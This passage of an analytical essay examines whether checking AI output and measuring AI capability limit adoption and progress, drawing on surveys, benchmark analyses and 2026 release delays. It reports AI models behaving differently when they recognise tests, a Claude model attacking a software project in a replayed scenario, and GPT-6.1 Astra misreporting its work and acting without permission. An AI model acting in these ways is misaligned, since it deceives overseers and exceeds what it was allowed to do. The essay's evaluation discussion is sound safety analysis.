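Reviewers may also read less closely as they get used to agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' patches in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second half, and the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Comments per review fell by 22% between a reviewer's first tenth of reviews and the last tenth. Better code would also explain more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly. But the longer wait suggests a growing queue of patches to review.

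### Work outside software

The evidence is thinner for other kinds of work, which have no equivalent of a test suite or a public record of reviews, but the formula suggests what to look for. In customer service, many mistakes do little harm and are found quickly, because a customer who gets the wrong refund will complain. An accountant can check a reconciliation by seeing whether the totals match, but has no such check for a sales forecast. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not find out for months, and the patient suffers most of the harm.

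In law, the time it takes to check a model's work depends on the kind of mistake. Looking up whether a cited case exists takes minutes, yet the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) didn't do it, and a New York judge fined them for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Checking whether a brief has missed the best argument takes much longer and requires a good lawyer. But checking is not yet the main limit in law, because models are still far from doing most legal work well enough. They have completed only about 16% of the tasks on Harvey's legal benchmark.

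Expertise seems to matter for using AI as well as for checking it. O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI on tasks outside their own fields. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but people far from the field did 13% worse than experts at carrying out the work. They may have been unable to recognise weak output, or unable to improve it when they did recognise it.

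US Census Bureau survey data give mixed evidence on whether checking is the main limit on what companies use AI for. If it were, companies should use AI most where results are easiest to check. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common use of generative AI is writing or editing, at 85% of firms whose workers use it, and a worker can usually read a draft quickly. Yet 45% of firms that use AI use it for strategy and business development, where it may take years to learn whether advice was good, compared with 41% that use it for IT. Production and distribution, where many results are easy to measure, are among the least common uses. Firms seem to choose tasks that involve a lot of text, whether or not they can check the answers. They may accept poor checks on strategy because a manager reads the advice and makes the decision anyway.

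### Why companies hold back

Most American firms do not use AI. In the Census survey, 18% used it in at least one business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share at 32% when it weights firms by number of employees. About 117,000 firms responded to the survey, only about a tenth of those asked.

Firms in the United States and Europe gave their reasons for not using AI in official surveys. The US figures cover North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI. They come from Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, except the figure for immature technology, which comes from the North Carolina Department of Commerce. The state's adoption rates are close to the national ones. The European figures are Eurostat's for 2025, from BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, and cover firms with at least ten workers that had considered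 AI. Firms could give several reasons in both surveys. The last column assumes, as in the earlier thought experiment about compute, that checks are free, instant and accurate.

| Reason | North Carolina | EU | Would free checks remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is not applicable or useful | 63% | 18% | No |
| Lack of knowledge or expertise | 22% | 70% | Only if firms lack the skill to judge AI's output |
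| Privacy, security or data protection | 22% | 53% | No |
| Unclear legal consequences | | 54% | Partly, because firms would make fewer harmful mistakes |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% | | Partly, because firms could discard bad output |
| Cost | 7% | | Only the part spent on checking |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because a firm that sees no use for AI is unlikely to have considered it. Lack of demand is the main obstacle for the American firms, while for the European firms it is lack of expertise, followed by law and data protection. In Euronews (2026), 6.0% of EU firms with more than 250 employees cite incompatibility with their existing systems and 5.5% cite cost, compared with 10.3% for lack of expertise.

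The surveys did not offer "we cannot tell whether the output is right" as an answer, so they cannot show how many firms would have chosen it. Some firms may have put such doubts under expertise, law or immature technology. Firms were also asked why they do not use AI, which is a different question from why a project stalls after it has begun. For example, a company might build an assistant to answer questions about orders without giving it access to the order records. A perfect checker would reject nearly all its answers, but the company would have to connect the records to improve them. If managers call this problem "unreliable output", the missing access will look like a shortage of evaluation.

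Firms that do use AI report little effect so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, and on average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 US executives and found gains that varied by sector. Slow checking could keep gains small, but so could light use. If AI saves 20% of the time on tasks that take up 7% of the working day, productivity rises by only about 1.4%, even if nobody has to check anything. Only 7% of euro-area firms said they used AI intensively, according to European Central Bank research reported in PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered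 ‘Intensive’ AI Users*.

### The costs of automating and of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu think checking will become the main obstacle even if it is not yet. They give each task a cost of automation and a cost of verification:

cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

cost to verify = w × t / S

H is the task's complexity, K is compute, and A and P are public and private knowledge. In the second formula, t is the time it takes to find out whether a result is right, S is the checker's experience, and w is the checker's wage. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to fail. More experienced people can check faster, but if doubling S more than doubles w, checking becomes more expensive.

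Suppose a task costs $100 to automate and $50 to verify. Ten times as much compute cuts the automation cost to $10 but leaves the verification cost at $50, so verification rises from a third of the total to five sixths. A company checks the work only if verification fits its budget for that task. Catalini and colleagues expect a growing amount of work to be cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

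This result depends on leaving compute out of the second formula. If AI reviewers shorten the time it takes to find a mistake, more compute lowers both costs. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI gives false confidence because the systems share blind spots, a problem also seen in tests of AI judges. But the company that He and colleagues studied substituted AI reviewers for human ones on a large scale without an obvious rise in faults. Verification costs there appear to have fallen, unless the faults have yet to surface.

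Their model also counts unverified work as worthless, which is too pessimistic. An unread patch that works is as useful as one that somebody has read. But they also predict that companies will deploy unverified work, because the company gets the benefit while others bear much of the risk, so finding unread code in use is consistent with their argument. The dispute is over whether the hidden damage outweighs the gains. A company could test this by randomly choosing which AI-written patches get a careful human review, then comparing the faults and repair costs in each group over the following years.

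### Managing without a full check

Companies can accept some output unchecked, check a sample, insure against mistakes, or make the supplier pay for them. Accepting everything costs qL on average. Comparing this with the cost of checking shows that a check is worth doing only if

q(1 − m)(L − R) > V

In the contract example, suppose a missed mistake wastes ten hours of work. If half of the summaries fail, a 20-minute check saves about four hours on average, so it is well worth doing. If a better model fails only 1% of the time, the same check saves about five minutes on average, so the company should stop checking. Checking remains worthwhile where mistakes are very serious, as in medicine.

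A company can estimate an AI system's failure rate by checking a random sample of its work. If it checks 100 of 10,000 summaries and finds two failures, it can be 95% confident that the rate is between about 0.2% and 7%. Sampling is much worse at finding rare, disastrous mistakes. If one of the 10,000 summaries contains a ruinous mistake, the sample has only a 1% chance of including it.

Insurance is better suited to rare disasters, because an insurer needs to know how often they happen and what they cost, but doesn't have to find each one in advance. Suppose 10,000 companies each pay $1,000 a year, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $500,000. The insurer collects $10 million and expects to pay out $5 million. But if many of the companies use the same model, one faulty update could cause 100 such losses at once and cost the insurer $50 million. Old claims records also become a poor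 guide to future losses when new models come into use.

Catalini and colleagues expect suppliers to sell guaranteed outcomes and take on this risk themselves. The company best placed to fix the model would then pay for its mistakes. Today the liability may fall on the business that uses the AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline did not have to check every answer in advance, because the passenger found the mistake and claimed for it. Liability works only for mistakes that somebody eventually notices and can prove, and a company that follows mediocre strategic advice for five years may never know that it has a claim.

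### Effects on model progress

Slow adoption could slow AI development, since revenue pays for compute and data. AI laboratories clearly need revenue, but there is less evidence that difficulty in checking AI's work limits that revenue. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, even though reviewers could not keep up. Customers pay for tokens whether or not anyone reads the resulting code. Over the same period, the number of patches per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so buyers may eventually decide that the extra spending is not worth it, and revenue could then fall some time after checking became a problem.

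Usage data could matter too. When a lawyer corrects an AI-written contract summary, the correction shows what was wrong, and a laboratory can train on it if the customer agrees. Catalini and colleagues argue that experts who check AI's work produce the data that will automate their own jobs. An approval without comment contains much less information, so the move towards silent approvals may make usage data less valuable even as usage grows. This is plausible, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much such corrections improve a model. Laboratories can also pay experts for corrections through companies such as Mercor, so slow adoption would make corrections more expensive without cutting off the supply. But it would deprive laboratories of records that only a working business can produce, such as how customers responded to a decision made by AI.

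## Whether progress slows when measurement fails

AI developers need to know whether each new model is better than the last, which became much harder to tell in 2026. If measurement limits progress, capabilities should have improved more slowly as the tests got worse, or at least more slowly than they would have with good tests.

### Tests that fill up

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the best models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, so the setup alone made a difference of almost 30 points. The test can't measure further improvement once the best model scores 100%.

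The same thing happened more slowly to MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. Humanity's Last Exam replaced MMLU as the standard hard test in early 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists it among its "legacy" evaluations.

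Researchers can still write harder tests. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name that covers fields such as chip design, law and materials science. The best model scores 12% on it. But the best models started much lower than that on ARC-AGI-3, which stayed hard for only eight months.

A model can also score well because it trained on similar tasks. In 2025 the best models had time horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of those tasks were public. A laboratory that trained on similar tasks, even by accident, could have lengthened its model's time horizon without making the model better at other work.

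Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in ordinary use. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate may therefore mean that they are safer, or only that they are better at spotting tests.

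### What time horizons can and can't show

Most test scores have no natural unit, so nobody can say whether going from 40% to 50% on one test is a bigger improvement than going from 80% to 90% on another. METR's time horizons avoid this by measuring tasks by how long they take people, which makes it possible to compare GPT-2, at two seconds, with GPT-5, at about three hours.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people can add much more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are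 tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes in 2023 and o1's was about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so much of the growth between them may have been in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

Time horizon estimates are least precise for the strongest models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR can estimate a horizon precisely only if the model fails many tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

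The human times are uncertain too. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the test suite METR adopted in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them. The estimated horizons also depend on the statistical method. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

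The growth rate has held up better than the horizons. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that errors in the human times barely affect the doubling time, but that the horizons themselves may be too low. METR averages the times of people who finished a task and ignores those who failed. If two programmers finish in four hours and two others give up after ten, METR counts it as a four-hour task, although a typical programmer would need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

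The doubling time depends more on which tasks METR includes. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the January data. The curves match past results equally well but give very different forecasts. The longer tasks in METR's November update should help until models can do most of those too.

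### What testing costs

Testing agents has become expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 a run, but testing one frontier model on all of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score, since one agent scored 28.5% on GAIA for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

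These prices cover only one attempt at each task. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% for a single run to 25% when it must succeed in all eight runs of a task. If it had a 60% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time, so it must be dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Running each task once can't show this, and running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill to about $320,000.

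Fixed sets of questions are much easier to shorten. Many of their questions separate strong models from weak ones in the same way, so a tester can drop most of them and learn almost as much. One method replaces MMLU's 14,000 questions with 100, with an error of about two percentage points. Another method cuts the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and keeps nearly the same ranking of models.

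For agents, the best comparable method cuts evaluation by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Agent benchmarks often have a few hundred tasks or fewer, and each task requires a long run whose outcome depends partly on chance, so dropping tasks soon makes the average unreliable. Some tests can hardly be shortened at all. In The Well, a benchmark for models that simulate physical systems, training one model takes 12 hours on a single chip, and evaluating one new design requires 80 such runs.

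With enough compute, laboratories can do this kind of evaluation. Suppose a laboratory is choosing between two versions of an agent, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 52%. The table uses the leaderboard's average price per run and assumes runs are independent.

| Runs of each version | Chance that the worse version scores higher | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 26% | $1,800 |
| 2,000 | 10% | $7,400 |
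| 8,000 | 0.6% | $29,000 |

Even the last row would be a trivial expense for Anthropic, which spends almost $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. When noise is the only problem, a shortage of evaluation is a shortage of compute. That shortage is not serious for a leading laboratory, but it is much more serious for universities and public testers. Hugging Face warns that reliable testing may end up concentrated in the companies that build the models.

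Running a test more times doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original τ-bench airline tasks, and more runs would only have made that figure more precise.

Compute also can't replace the people who provide a standard of comparison. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. A laboratory could easily afford that, but the task would take four weeks of full-time work, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. The best models' time horizons currently double in less than four months, so a test that takes many months to prepare may be too easy by the time it is ready.

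### Why flawed benchmarks worked

Machine learning advanced for decades even though researchers tested models in a way that broke the rules of statistics. They put the test questions, which they should have kept secret, online and competed over them for years. In theory, this should have produced models that were good at the tests and little else. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt therefore calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports.

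In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt explains that model rankings carry over from one test to another even though scores don't. A model's accuracy on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind much of the progress of the 2010s, is a poor guide to its accuracy on other images, but models that did better on ImageNet generally did better elsewhere too. To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

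Researchers often need only a ranking, because a team choosing between two designs has to know which is better, not how good either is. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* calls this using a benchmark as a compass, as opposed to a certificate, which is evidence that a model has reached a particular level. METR's results fit this distinction fairly well. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons, so the direction is more dependable than the level. A ranking can still mislead a whole field if it rewards the wrong thing and everyone follows it.

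Hardt thinks even rankings have become less reliable. Models now train on much of the web, so a worse model may rank higher because its training data happened to resemble the test. Testers can correct for this by training every model on the same practice material before the test.

A leaderboard that combines tests by averaging models' ranks can also reverse the order of two unchanged models when others are added. Suppose model A beats model B on the first two of three tests and loses on the third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models then join, coming last on the first two tests but finishing between B and A on the third, A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead.

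Hardt's greatest worry is that models will become more capable than the people who grade them. Other models could do the grading, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias can at most double the effective number of expert grades. A laboratory with 500 expert-graded answers would get at most the equivalent of another 500 from its AI judge.

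### Faster progress with worse tests

The strongest evidence against the idea that measurement limits progress is that in 2026 measurement got worse while capabilities accelerated. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues write that capabilities "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". In April, Lee could reasonably suspect that the acceleration was a statistical artefact, but that is hard to believe now. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is as easy to measure as ever, has fallen much faster since early 2026, and nobody needs a benchmark to see that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

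This evidence shows that developers can improve models without good public tests, but not that bad tests are harmless. Rapid progress brings scores close to the maximum, where tests no longer distinguish well between models. Measurement would therefore get worse in a year of rapid progress even if bad tests were slowing that progress down.

Laboratories probably have better measures than the public does. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and Anthropic keeps its own index of capabilities. People who think evaluation is scarce can point this out in reply, but doing so weakens their case, because if the leading laboratories can measure their models well enough, measurement isn't scarce where most of the progress happens.

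A better reply is that outsiders can't see misdirected effort. Stanford HAI's *Squashing fantastic bugs* warns that benchmark errors can lead developers to put resources into weaker models or hold back good ones. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that "hill-climbing", or raising a score, "is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." A laboratory that doubled its pace this year might have tripled it with better tests, and nobody would notice the difference.

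This may well be happening, but the argument fits any rate of progress, so it needs separate evidence. A laboratory could take 100 past decisions it based on quick tests, re-evaluate the options with many more runs and expert graders, and count how many decisions it would reverse. If it would reverse three, poor measurement is barely slowing it, but if it would reverse 30, better tests might be among the best investments it could make.

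### Delayed releases

Measurement visibly delays model releases. Developers usually need to certify that a model is safe enough to release, and a model that is safer than the last one may still not be.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The improved abilities and the worse alignment results may be connected. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had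 to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

This delay happened because OpenAI lacked a way to make the model persistent without making it overstep, not because it lacked evaluation. OpenAI's tests found the faults, and free, instant tests would only have led it to cancel the release sooner. OpenAI has since acknowledged, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Only the time spent testing counts as a delay due to evaluation, and the rest is spent fixing the faults.

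Uncertainty played a larger part in OpenAI's August restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, because the evidence of the model's hacking capabilities was still preliminary, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further evaluations had confirmed those capabilities. A faster test would have ended the uncertainty sooner, but OpenAI would still have needed the stronger safeguards. If the model had turned out not to have those capabilities, slow evaluation would have caused the whole delay.

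Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

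### Slower releases and slower capabilities

These decisions have very different effects on capabilities. The estimates in the table come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Decision | What has to wait | Estimated delay to capabilities |
|---|---|---|
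| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers | No estimate; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Customers | No estimate |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | The next model | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models in research | Research on later models | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |

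A six-week delay to a training run may set progress back by only a few days, because research continues in the meantime and the run starts with better methods. A 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps doing it, because it postpones the help that each new model gives in building the next. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a delay that makes a company lose its lead may hardly change when the technology arrives.

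Slower releases could still slow capability progress indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. The effect would be more direct if developers had to pass a safety evaluation before training a model or using it themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally.

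Rules that tie capability limits to safety need evaluators that can certify a level of safety, and it isn't clear that anyone has them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls for shared limits on how capable AI systems become. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't settle where the threshold is or how a developer would pass the check. Lifland supports mandatory assessments but expects disputes over judgement calls, given the current state of the science.

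The assessments would also take time. METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took eleven weeks. If every new frontier model needed an assessment that long before training could continue, and each model built on the one before, a laboratory could produce fewer than five models a year, however many chips it had.
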